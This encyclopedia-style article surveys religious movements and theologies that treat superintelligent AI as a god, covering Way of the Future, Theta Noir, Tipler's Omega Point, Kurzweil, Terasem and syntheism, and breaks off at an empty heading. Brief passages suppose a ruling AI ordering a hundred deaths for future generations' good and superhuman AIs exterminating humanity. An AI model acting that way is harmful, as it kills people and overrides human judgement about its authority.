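# Religious movements and theologies that treat superintelligent AI as a god

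## What treating an AI as a god means

A few small groups worship AI or await a future AI as their god. Many more people ask a chatbot spiritual questions, usually without thinking the chatbot holy. Some religious leaders and scholars condemn devotion to AI as idolatry. These responses bear on a question that nobody can yet test. If an AI far more capable than any human held decisive power over the world, kept everyone alive, fed and housed, and made every important decision, would people come to revere it?

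Researchers use the term "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. As far as anyone knows, none exists. A ruling AI would be a superintelligence with decisive power over human affairs, whether it treated people well or badly. Many who expect a superintelligence also expect a singularity, the moment when AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer events.

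Within the AI field, "superintelligence" refers to future systems that would outdo humans at every skill, as Schwartz (2026) explains in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, and only this older sense raises questions about gods. The word recently gained a second, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", so it covers today's chatbots.

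### Three ideas of a god

Whether a superintelligence could count as a god depends on what one means by "god". Philosophers of religion mostly mean a being without equal. *On Counting Gods* (Tuggy 2017) reserves the word for this idea, one version of which is the uncreated creator of everything else. There can be at most one such creator, because if there were two, each would have to be uncreated and also created by the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God*, believers in this God largely agree that God is present everywhere, all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. An AI might approach some of these attributes, but it could never be the uncreated creator, because engineers made it out of materials that already existed, and no later increase in its powers would change that.

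Many religions have lesser gods, which Tuggy calls deities. A deity is a self, a being capable of a point of view, knowledge and intentional action. It has far more power than ordinary humans over the things humans care about, and some of that power is supernatural, so the laws of nature do not wholly constrain it. Deities can have beginnings, rivals and bad tempers. The Greek Olympians, for example, controlled the forces of nature and oversaw human affairs, but they came to power by overthrowing the older Titans (Bileta, 2025, *The Pantheon of Greek Gods and Goddesses (The Complete List)*).

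A superintelligence would probably meet Tuggy's condition of power and might or might not be a self, but it would not be supernatural. Tuggy added that last condition to exclude Superman, whose feats are extraordinary but follow natural laws, perhaps ones unknown to the rest of us. He wasn't writing about AI, but an AI that cured every disease would do it with chemistry, so his definition would make it a superhero rather than a god. People under its rule might be unable to tell the difference, however, and Tuggy allows that the boundary is vague.

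People have given divine honours to beings who would fail his test. The encyclopedia entry *God, Concepts of* cites the worship of Roman emperors to show that even "superhuman" does not cover every god. Culture probably matters too. In 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New Scientist* article, the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan describes his country's traditional gods as powerful neighbours who hold office, and says the Chinese imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a relative. In the same article, the American writer Annalee Newitz traces the Western idea of superintelligence to Christianity's almighty God. Two writers' impressions are thin evidence about whole civilisations, but a person who grew up with limited gods could call a machine a god more easily than a Christian could, and would be claiming less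 by it.

Something can also hold the highest place in a person's life in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God and Other Ultimates* describes three ways a thing can be ultimate: as the most fundamental reality, as the most valuable thing, or as the source of the deepest fulfilment, such as salvation. Some philosophers think the last is enough by itself. Someone who expects a superintelligence to abolish death could consider it ultimate in that way while knowing that a company built it.

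An idol is a god only to its worshippers. Idolatry means giving a made thing the worship that a religion reserves for God alone, and the blog post *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026) expresses the worry that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine". An idol need not be a statue, since the theologian Paul Tillich also called total commitment to a nation or a party idolatrous. Calling something an idol means that worshipping it is a mistake, however capable it is. A religious critic could accept that a superintelligence would run the world better than humans do and still call it an idol.

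### From a figure of speech to worship

News stories about people who treat AI as a god run together four things of very different weight: religious language, deference, reverence and worship.

Religious language means calling an AI a god, an oracle or a saviour as a figure of speech, without devotion. For example, an office worker might ask "the oracle" for a spreadsheet formula. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used religious language when he spoke of a "magical intelligence in the sky". The Heidelberg religion scholar Prohl quotes the phrase in *AI and Religion* (2026).

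Deference is accepting an AI's advice or decisions because one thinks it knows better. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) describes Rudy Vazquez, a construction worker in Florida who heard a passage from Isaiah in church, did not understand it, and had given up on getting a proper answer from his pastors. He asked an AI to explain the chapter and found the explanation helpful. Nothing in his account suggests that he thought the AI was holy. Another interviewee, the retired audiologist Brent Hill, defers less because he checks AI's answers about the end times against the Bible.

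Reverence is sincere awe and devotion toward something a person believes is far above them, with or without ritual. Prohl reports that some users find a chatbot's answers to personal questions so exact that a power superior to humans seems to be guiding them. That impression becomes reverence if it leads to lasting awe and devotion.

Worship is reverence that people express in acts, such as prayer, ritual, offerings or a vow of obedience. Someone who thanks an AI in prayer every morning and asks for its protection is worshipping it. Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded, is the best-known attempt to organise such worship. People can also use an AI in prayer without worshipping it. For example, Amy Wight, a witch for thirty years whom NPR interviewed, takes ideas for prayers from AI and writes the final versions herself.

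Evidence for a lower step is not evidence for a higher one, because each step adds something. Someone can call an AI a god as a figure of speech without holding any belief about it. Deference requires a belief that the AI is competent. People follow a pharmacist's instructions because of the same kind of belief, without worshipping the pharmacist. Reverence adds a feeling about where one stands in relation to the AI, and worship adds acts. If millions of people tell a survey that they follow chatbots' advice, this is evidence that they think chatbots are accurate, but the number who feel awe could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of them. Few people will probably revere an AI they have never listened to, so deference may be where reverence starts, but researchers would have to measure directly how often it goes further.

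In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, discusses with Brickell why AI enthusiasts like words such as "prophet" and "salvation". She thinks that people who talk this way are often uneasy about religious practices such as praying or keeping icons, which they regard as leftovers from a less rational age. They may find the words easy to use because they are sure that doing so will never lead to a ritual. Mavrodes (1998) also points out in *Monotheism* that a person may believe that several gods exist and worship only one, so someone could sincerely conclude that a superintelligence was a god and decline to worship it.

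Outward acts of worship also do not prove inner feeling. Performed reverence is worship that people carry out from fear, habit or advantage, without sincere reverence. Tuggy mentions cultures that honour some of their deities in "only perfunctory and formalized ways", and someone watching worshippers at a Roman emperor's altar could not have told which of them were devout and which were being prudent. If a ruling AI controlled food, housing and medicine, everyone under it would have a reason to look devoted, so full temples would be very weak evidence of what people felt.

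### What the devotion is aimed at

Some believers are devoted to a future superintelligence, others to an existing chatbot, and others to a cosmic mind that they think speaks through a chatbot.

Theta Noir, a self-described spiritual collective, belongs to the first group. Its members await MENA, a superintelligence with divine powers that will one day grant humanity "the great upgrade", according to Ámbito's *La IA está cambiando la religión*. The article also shows how easily a future superintelligence can be confused with existing chatbots. It quotes Singler on "religious improvisation", in which intense exchanges with chatbots and like-minded seekers lead people to start loosely organised religions. It then gives Theta Noir as the example, although MENA does not exist yet and the collective does not treat any current chatbot as its god.

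People devoted to a present-day chatbot treat the system itself as the higher being. Prohl explains that the system can come to seem all-knowing because it answers nearly any question within seconds, and present everywhere because it sits on a phone that its owner carries everywhere. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the religion scholar Shipley (2026) uses the phrase "generative charisma" for a related effect, in which the answers seem more personal and insightful the longer the exchange goes on, until the user takes the system for a uniquely perceptive guide.

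People who believe in a cosmic mind regard the chatbot as its mouthpiece. Shipley describes a mindfulness teacher, Vy Le, for whom AI is a "channeling" tool that helps people find an inner guru. He also describes GitaGPT, which offers guidance from the Bhagavad Gita through AI avatars of Krishna, a Hindu god worshipped for thousands of years before the software existed. The psychologist DeSteno (2026), in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, writes that believers in God are more inclined than others to accept what a chatbot tells them as divinely sanctioned knowledge. They are trusting God through a chatbot, which is different from worshipping the AI.

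The three objects of devotion can be told apart by what would happen if the company switched the chatbot off. A person devoted to the chatbot would lose their god, while a person who heard a cosmic mind through it could look for another way to reach that mind. Theta Noir would keep waiting for its future superintelligence. Reports of chatbot revelations often leave out which of these the person believed. The distinction matters for the question of a ruling AI because none of the three objects is one. Present chatbots exist but do not govern anybody, and a future superintelligence governs only in its followers' imagination.

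### New religious movements, and whether AI culture is a religion

Scholars call a religious group of modern origin a new religious movement. The sociologist Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, explains that they came to prefer this term from the 1970s because "cult" had become an accusation, and calling a group a cult would prejudge whether it exploits its members. She defines a new religious movement as a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. She counts as religion whatever offers answers to ultimate questions, such as the purpose of life or what happens at death. This does not require belief in a god. The Raelian movement, for example, calls itself an atheistic religion.

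Barker says these movements vary enormously, but she lists traits to look for. Converts are more zealous than people who grew up in a faith, and they often leave as quickly as they joined. Many movements have a charismatic founder who answers to nobody. They tend to draw sharp lines between insiders and outsiders, and outsiders tend to distrust them. They also change quickly, especially when a prophecy fails. Believers may then recalculate the date or decide that the event took place in the spirit world. Groups that expect a superintelligence within a few years risk the same kind of failure.

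A small group that awaits an AI god can be a new religious movement by Barker's test. The hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots are not one because, as Shipley notes, they have no creed, congregation or membership. But Shipley adds that the scholar J. Gordon Melton thinks no checklist can capture every new form of religion. Melton's view allows the broader claim that the culture around AI is already a religion, even though nobody has joined it.

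Prohl writes that AI "has long since become a religion", but not because people worship machines. She asks whether dealings with AI have themselves taken on a religious character, leaving aside the use of AI inside existing religions, such as sermon-writing software. Her working definition of religion is a cultural practice in which assumptions that go beyond verifiable cause and effect take hold, and in which objects and practices make them plausible. Technology leaders, science fiction and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death) supply the assumptions by presenting AI as a superhuman force. Images reinforce them, such as the many pictures of a human and a robot hand reaching toward each other in imitation of Michelangelo. Daily use also makes them plausible, because a chatbot answers at once, in words fitted to the person asking,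 whereas a person who prays has to work out whether an event was an answer. Prohl accepts that users generally do not think of this as religion, but she does not regard their opinion as decisive.

Nathan Harrison-Clarke, a doctoral researcher, writes in the University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?* that he does not believe AI is a religion. He was surprised to hear the broadcaster Tucker Carlson tell Sam Altman that it obviously was, because it gives more certain answers than any person can. Harrison-Clarke proposes the term "prompted religion" for practices in which religious meaning, authority and ritual emerge from prompting an AI. One of his examples is a church in Lucerne that put an AI avatar of Jesus in a confessional for two months in 2024, using AI as a new medium for Christianity. He worries about how much authority religions will hand over to technology companies.

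Both scholars think that authority is moving toward these systems, and they differ mainly over the label. A third scholar, Peter Kirchschlaeger, rejects the label for a different reason. In the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), he argues that AI lacks essential elements of a religion, above all the possibility of a personal relationship with the divine. This is too strict as a general test, because Theravada Buddhism typically involves a search for the ultimate good without worship of a personal god, and hardly anyone denies that it is a religion.

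Prohl's definition has the opposite fault. Someone who relies on an AI because its answers keep turning out to be correct is making an ordinary judgement from evidence, which involves nothing beyond verifiable cause and effect. As AI systems improve, more of their users' trust will be of this kind, and her definition will cover less of it. The more cautious phrase in Rähme and Prohl (2025), "formations analogous to religion", fits the facts better. Even if Prohl is right about the label, most of what she documents is religious language and deference among people who don't think of themselves as having a religion.

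## Arguments that a superintelligence would be a god

Some people argue that a superintelligence would deserve to be called a god in earnest. Anthony Levandowski, the founder of Way of the Future, told *Wired* in 2017 that engineers were going to create an AI that "will effectively be a god". He granted that it would not make lightning or cause hurricanes, but said it would be "a billion times smarter than the smartest human" and asked what else people were going to call it. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein quotes the interview in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

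### From "much smarter" to "god"

Levandowski's figure of a billion has no clear meaning. Intelligence tests rank people against one another, and no unit exists for measuring one mind as a billion times as intelligent as another. A machine could run a billion times faster than a brain, or in a billion copies, but extra speed helps much more with some problems than with others. A billion times more computing power would let forecasters predict the weather only somewhat further ahead. The Next Web (2017) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that in 2045 humans will multiply their own intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. If that much intelligence made a god, those humans would be gods too.

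Even a measurably enormous gap in intelligence would not necessarily make a superintelligence a god to humans. Humans are far cleverer than ants and can feed or drown a colony, yet we are not gods to ants in any interesting sense. A defender of Levandowski could reply that ants cannot form the idea of a god, whereas humans would understand that something stood far above them. But that reply makes godhood depend on what the weaker party believes, so the size of the gap hardly matters. Roman emperors, for example, were worshipped though they were no cleverer than their subjects.

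A better argument starts from what the AI would do. One of the founders of AGI House, a group home for software developers, told a *New York Times* reporter that AI would achieve the outcomes that religions expect of their deities. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick discusses the remark in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* Outcomes alone are not enough either. People in India used to pray to the goddess Shitala for protection from smallpox, and vaccination eventually gave them that protection, but vaccination is not a god. People could ask a superintelligence for things, however, and it could agree, refuse or set conditions. In that respect it would be quite like the Greek gods, at least to someone bringing a sacrifice. Calling it a god on these grounds is defensible, provided one drops Tuggy's requirement that gods be supernatural, though whether anyone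 ought to worship it is a separate question.

### The divine attributes one by one

When Levandowski announced a revival of his church in 2023, he spoke of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and maybe help and guide us. Some of these claims about divine attributes are more plausible than others.

Omniscience is the divine attribute that a superintelligence could most easily match. It could read the whole internet, along with unpublished data from household appliances and factory sensors, and base forecasts on all of it. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, calls the result "constructed omniscience". Theologians traditionally mean something stronger, that God knows every truth, including what each person will freely choose, without inferring it from evidence. An AI would have to predict the future from present measurements, and small errors in those measurements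 grow. Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, still sees a difficulty for theology. If algorithms predict human choices more and more accurately, philosophers may have to look elsewhere for what is special about God's knowledge, perhaps in moral understanding.

Some philosophers use a less demanding definition of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which God has the greatest knowledge, power and goodness that can exist together, which might not include knowing every truth. This definition does little to support calling an AI a god, because an AI that engineers could improve next year does not have the greatest possible knowledge.

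Uyar argues that an AI could be present everywhere through the internet, which 5.35 billion people, about two thirds of humanity, used in January 2024. He adds that brain implants might one day let people reach an AI just by thinking, as believers reach God in prayer. Because this presence depends on equipment, a person fleeing an AI might only need to get out of range of a network, whereas Jonah, in the Bible, can't escape God even by boarding a ship. A ruling AI with sensors in every street and home would leave few places out of range, and its subjects would have good reason to feel constantly watched.

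Uyar concedes that a superintelligence could not be omnipotent, and notes that it could not create matter. However, it might have nearly unlimited power over a world it simulated. The philosophy blogger exapologist (2016), in *A Quick Thought on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Philosophy*, suggests for this sort of reason that God may not exist "yet". If programs can be conscious, the people inside a simulation would owe their whole world to the AI, which could suspend their laws of nature at will. It would be supernatural to them, so it could pass even Tuggy's test for a deity, though to people outside the simulation it would still be a machine.

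Providence means that God cares for the world and directs it toward good ends. An AI that distributed food and medicine, prevented wars and planned centuries ahead would do much of what people ask for in prayer, but nothing guarantees that its ends would be good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so making an AI cleverer would not by itself make it kinder. Kaebnick reaches a similar conclusion through Plato's puzzle about whether God chooses things because they are good or they are good because God chooses them. Believers can answer that God and goodness are inseparable, but nobody can plausibly say that about an AI.

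Judgement requires knowledge of what people have done and also the right to judge them. An AI with complete records might be more consistent than any human court. Uyar thinks it would not inherently have moral authority, but he worries that people would grant it some. In his example, an AI that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others names a hundred people to be killed tomorrow for the good of future generations. Believers have often accepted disasters as serving a greater good, and people might excuse the AI in the same way. Its record of ending and preventing wars would be evidence that it could foresee consequences, but would not settle whether anyone may kill a hundred people to bring about good ones.

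Raising the dead is the most speculative parallel between a superintelligence and a god. An AI might rebuild a person as a simulation from letters, recordings, DNA and the memories of relatives, but for most of the dead, hardly any of this material survives. Philosophers disagree about whether even a simulation based on a perfect record would be the dead person or a copy with the same memories. Believers in resurrection also face the problem of copies, but they believe God has lost no information.

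### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, tried to show that physics leads to a mind with all these powers. He took the name "Omega Point" from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as converging on a final union with God. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, presented the theory to theologians as pure physics.

He defines life as information processing, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test by conversing so much like a human that a judge cannot tell the difference. Life lasts forever, in his sense, if it processes an infinite amount of information before time ends and can keep enlarging its memory. Without a growing memory, a mind would eventually repeat the same thoughts. His definition depends on the number of thoughts rather than the time they take. If a mind's first thought takes one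 second and each later thought takes half as long as the one before, it has infinitely many thoughts in two seconds.

Thermodynamics limits how much a civilisation can compute. Storing a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature. The total number of bits therefore cannot exceed a constant times ∫(P/T)dt, where P is the power used and T is the temperature. Tipler needs this integral to be infinite. A universe that expands forever gets colder, so each bit takes less energy, but its parts move so far apart that signalling between them takes ever more energy. Communication eventually fails, so Tipler concludes that the universe must collapse.

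As a universe collapses, its temperature rises without limit, and processing each bit takes a huge amount of energy. But most collapsing universes shrink at different rates in different directions, which makes the radiation hotter in some directions than in others. Temperature differences can be used to do work, and Tipler argues that these would supply enough energy for infinite computation in the finite time remaining.

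Most collapsing universes would develop event horizons, boundaries that cut off communication between regions. In a rare kind, all regions stay in contact until time ends in a single point, the Omega Point. Life would have to spread through the entire cosmos to survive that long. Near the end, it would be everywhere, control all matter and energy, and hold unlimited information, so Tipler calls the Omega Point omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient.

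Tipler argues that the same unlimited capacity would make resurrection possible. Light from everyone who has ever lived is still travelling, and it would converge on the Omega Point, which could use it to simulate the dead. If that light were not enough, the final minds could use brute force and simulate every possible version of our world, including the real one. Tipler holds that a perfect simulation of a person is alive, and that it could have an improved body that never dies. Brute force is less comforting, because the possible histories would include countless people almost exactly like somebody's grandmother, with nothing to show which of them had actually lived.

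Tipler also wants his God to exist necessarily, as many philosophers think God must. He argues that a universe is fundamentally a mathematical structure, and that it exists physically if it contains beings who experience themselves as existing. Any logically coherent universe with an Omega Point would then have to exist. Even if that is right, we might live in one without an Omega Point. Tipler conjectured that only one universe would satisfy his conditions.

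Theologians disagreed about how relevant Tipler's theory was to theology. The German theologian Pannenberg, whose questions to scientists Tipler was answering, asked readers who disliked the talk of computers to notice how broadly Tipler uses the word "computer". A critic writing for Internet Infidels doubts that theologians should be interested in the theory, because it is unlikely to preserve the spirit of traditional doctrines.

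### What cosmic acceleration does to the theory

The first testable prediction of the Omega Point theory was that the universe would eventually collapse. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes this discovery as unfortunate for the theory. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy drives the acceleration and the universe expands forever, so there is no Omega Point.

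Tipler told the science journalist John Horgan that expecting the acceleration to come during the contraction was "the worst mistake of my life". In the same interview, published in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), he still defends the collapse, with a new argument. Black holes slowly evaporate, and he holds that if one evaporated completely, it would destroy information and so violate a basic law of quantum mechanics. He concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating. Many physicists reject the premise because they think the information escapes in the radiation. Stephen Hawking, who discovered the problem, accepted that view in 2004. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) proposes a similar rule, that the universe ends before black holes can produce the paradox, but only as a conjecture.

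Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which surveys galaxies, have made a collapse somewhat more plausible because they suggest that dark energy is changing over time. Ngo describes three futures that remain possible: endless rapid expansion, expansion that slows toward a standstill, and collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted one model of dark energy to the data and estimated that the universe will last 33 billion years in total, which leaves about 20 billion. They say the data allow a wide range of values and the observations still need checking.

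Even this collapse would come too soon for life from Earth to engulf the universe, as Tipler's theory requires. A rough calculation from the best-fit figures shows that light leaving Earth today would travel only about a third of the way to the edge of the currently observable universe before the universe ended.

Physicists also dispute whether a shrinking universe could hold infinite information. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. Ellis and Coule argue that this limit falls to zero as the universe shrinks to nothing. *Genesis*, a paper defending Tipler's theory, replies that their form of the limit cannot apply in a universe without event horizons, because it would violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies where the law should still hold. This reply may answer the objection, but it does not show that the capacity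 is infinite. Tipler says that almost all the computation would happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, a scale at which nobody has tested any theory.

Tipler told Horgan that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity but that he was not worried, because they would know that they could resurrect us and would be morally obliged to. If there is no Omega Point, they could not resurrect us, and even if there is one, they might not care about the obligation.

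### Kurzweil's evolving God and de Garis's war

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that evolution produces ever more complexity, knowledge, beauty, creativity and love. Monotheists describe God as having such qualities without limit, so he concludes that evolution moves toward God, though it never arrives. He expects technology to continue the process, with human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. According to Epstein, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon says Kurzweil would hold that God does not exist yet.

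Biologists would dispute the first step of Kurzweil's argument, since evolution has no general tendency toward intelligence or love. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without either, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. Technology may well have such a direction, because people choose what to improve. But even a number that doubles every year stays finite and gets no closer to infinity, so it is odd to describe growth as approaching an unlimited God. Kurzweil's claim works better if God is an ideal that we can resemble more or less closely, but then ordinary things such as good schooling also move people toward God.

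In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on building artificial brains, describes future "artilects" (artificial intellects) as godlike and vastly more capable than humans. He forecast a war over whether to build them, late in this century, with billions of deaths. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects as humanity's highest purpose. "Terrans" would be willing to kill to prevent it because they would fear that artilects would wipe humans out.

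De Garis bases his death toll partly on extending the growth in war deaths since the early nineteenth century, a trend that has not continued since 1945. He also assumes that neither side would accept a compromise, such as building limited systems under joint control. More usefully, he observes that the conflict would only require one side to believe it was building a god and the other to believe that the machine would kill them.

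### The apocalyptic pattern

The religion scholar Robert Geraci argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that forecasts like these repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, and hoped to live there in glorified bodies. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec are similarly dissatisfied with the limits of biology. They expect a sudden transformation, after which minds will move from mortal bodies into machines and intelligence will spread through the cosmos. Progress in computing brings about this transformation, as God does in the older texts. Tipler himself identifies his simulated bodies with the "spiritual body" that Paul promises in the New Testament.

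Geraci describes the pattern without judging whether the forecasts are true, but others use it as an accusation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials give the bundle its name. Roughly, these movements hope to use technology to transcend human limits, to reason better, or to do the most good for people now and in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its promise of utopia drives the race to build general AI, while the harms fall on people who are already marginalised. Defenders object that the acronym lumps together people who disagree, including some who want to build superintelligence quickly and some who want to stop it.

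A forecast can follow an apocalyptic pattern and still be true. Someone could predict an asteroid strike in the language of Revelation and be right about the asteroid. The pattern does affect how much weight others should give to believers' confidence. If Kurzweil's readers would have found a story of imminent salvation appealing whatever the evidence, their conviction is weak evidence that the story is true, and we have to look at the technical case. That case is stronger for very capable AI than for immortality or resurrection, though the apocalyptic story tends to present them together.

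The pattern also fits opposite forecasts. Bernstein reports in *Could AI be the next Jesus?* that the writer Paul Kingsnorth expects AI to lead to beings like the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. The investor Peter Thiel, who paid for one of Tipler's experiments, suggests that the Antichrist could be someone who promises safety from technological change. Both men use the same story, so we cannot use it to decide which of them is right.

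### How company leaders use religious language

Heads of AI companies have used religious language for years. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that Sam Altman has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has called AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence". At a London developer event, Altman said working on AI models felt like being "on the side of the angels", according to an engineer's account in The Decoder.

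Describing AI in religious terms may be good for business. Epstein told Bernstein that companies seeking trillions of dollars benefit from a way of thinking that helps people overcome their scepticism. The anthropologist Webb Keane similarly says that crediting AI with divine powers strengthens the corporations that sell it. Neither observation shows that people who use such language are insincere, or that they think AI is a god.

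In September 2025 Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman whether he had ever sensed something divine in AI. Altman answered that nothing about it felt divine or spiritual to him, and added that he was Jewish, with a fairly traditional view of the world (The Singju Post, *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*). Roytburg (2025), in *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, thought Altman came across at times as a Frankenstein-like figure, haunted by the scale of what he had made.

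On 3 October 2026 Altman went further, writing on X that he was "very uncomfortable" when people credit AI models with "religious force" or give up their own judgement to them. He called this a safety issue. These are separate concerns, since a person can surrender their judgement to a chatbot without any religious feeling. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, read the post as a veiled criticism of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Days earlier the *New York Times* had reported that Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah was meeting religious leaders to discuss whether models might be conscious and how to give them morals. Olah had also considered whether models could make something like a Catholic confession to shape their later behaviour. That idea is far from treating the AI as a god, because the AI would be the one confessing.

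## Transhumanist religions that expect humans to build or become God

Kurzweil's God, which evolution approaches but never reaches, has no congregation, but several small transhumanist groups share a similar hope and have creeds, regular meetings and in some cases rituals. Their members think that God, or a community of gods, lies at least partly in the future, and that technology will help to bring it about. Most of them expect humans, or the descendants of humans, to become the superior beings, rather than to serve a superior machine.

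Much of the theory comes from Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and was its president for ten years. In *Transfigurism*, Cannon (2019) traces the idea to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted humanity's common task to be resurrecting its ancestors through technology, and to Teilhard, from whom Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point". Groups that call themselves both religious and transhumanist appeared only after 2000.

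### Becoming divine or bowing to a machine

In *Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2008) compared hopes for AI with hopes for the Messiah. Some believers wait passively for the Messiah, and some try to create the conditions in which he will arrive. Others take on his role themselves and work for everyone's salvation. Cannon thought most people who expected a superintelligence were too much like the first two groups, because even those who worked hard to make AI friendly assumed that salvation would come from something outside themselves. He granted that some people who identify with the Messiah "are rightly considered lunatics", but he wanted people to absorb the technology and take on its powers, which he called a "sacrament of human enhancement".

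Cannon expected AI to merge gradually with human minds, because phones and the internet already hold part of what people know. AI systems have since improved far faster than human minds, so the separate superintelligence he hoped to avoid now looks more likely. In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*, Cannon (2026) still recommends "intimate integration", but warns that the chance to steer superhuman intelligence "toward communion rather than domination" is passing.

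### Raising the dead by engineering

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and computer scientist, worked as a manager at the European Space Agency before he founded the Turing Church, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*. The name plays on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle in computer science that, roughly, a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Some transhumanists infer from this that a computer could run a human mind. Prisco's main text is *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018).

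Prisco calls the Turing Church "my personal religion". He believes in a superintelligent "cosmic operating system" that pushes this universe and others toward quality. He also believes that humans and their "mind children" will become cosmic engineers who help remake the universe and resurrect the dead. His God is only partly in the future, because the cosmic mind is already at work and future engineers will join in.

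In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, Prisco suggests that future superintelligences might rebuild the dead by scanning the past or by simulation, much as Tipler's Omega Point would. He says people can prepare while alive through "soft uploading", which means recording enough of their lives for someone to reconstruct their minds later. He adds that if a transcendent mind is computing our reality, miracles and resurrection would be possible within physics. Nobody knows how to scan the past in enough detail to rebuild the dead, so the hope depends on undiscovered physics.

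A reporter for Vice's *The Turing Church Preaches the Religion of the Future* found Prisco's supporters meeting in Second Life, an online virtual world. The church now consists mainly of a website, a podcast and a loose group of people interested in the edges of science and religion. An abstract for one of Prisco's talks, in IEET's *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, promises the emotional benefits of religion "without the flaws of many traditional religions". (IEET is a transhumanist think tank.)

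Terasem has a fuller creed and more practices. Martine Rothblatt, who founded the satellite radio company Sirius and the drug company United Therapeutics, started it in 2004 with her wife, Bina. They took inspiration from Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, whose heroine founds a religion called Earthseed. Terasem teaches four truths: "Life is Purposeful", "Death is Optional", "God is Technological" and "Love is Essential". A short book, *The Truths of Terasem*, explains them, as do 101 podcast episodes about the book.

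In *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, Gabriel Rothblatt (2013) explains Terasem's third truth to mean that God emerges as people cooperate in developing technology. On that account God is still unfinished, and no existing computer is God. He lists three rituals: members upload personal information so that someone might revive them later, they meet and spread the message, which Terasem calls networking, and they meditate. Terasem calls itself a "transreligion" because members may keep their own faith. It also lets them beam a digital copy of themselves into space, as Concordia University, Nebraska, notes in a survey of technological religions.

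The Rothblatts' original non-profit has dissolved, but two other Terasem bodies remain, a foundation and a transreligion. The foundation runs Lifenaut, where people store their personal data, and BINA48, a talking robot modelled on Bina Rothblatt. The transreligion hosts the movement's journals. In *Terasem*, Prisco writes that he joined in 2011 and that colloquia take place on Zoom every July and December, alternating between spaceflight and the study of consciousness.

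Members often belong to more than one of these groups, so adding up membership lists would overstate the total. Cannon's podcast, *Lincoln Cannon*, includes an obituary of Mike Perry, a cryonics researcher who belonged to Terasem, the Christian and Mormon associations and at least three other immortalist groups.

### Syntheism

The Swedish musician Alexander Bard and the writer Jan Söderqvist set out a version without resurrection in *Syntheism: Creating God in the Internet Age* (2014). They argue that humans have always invented their gods. Atheists usually conclude that people should stop, whereas syntheists conclude that people should go on doing it, knowingly and together. Bard and Söderqvist give God four names: Atheos for the void, Pantheos for the universe, Entheos for difference and change, and Syntheos for the god that people create between them. They take the internet seriously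 as a form of Syntheos, and Bard has given a talk called *What if the Internet Is God?*

Syntheists favour gatherings in which everyone takes part. The number of followers is unclear. They can feel awe at belonging to a community without believing in any superhuman person, so syntheism requires much less belief than Terasem or the Turing Church. Such a god would also be hard to obey, since it has no will apart from that of the people who make it.

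### Theosis and the Christian and Mormon associations

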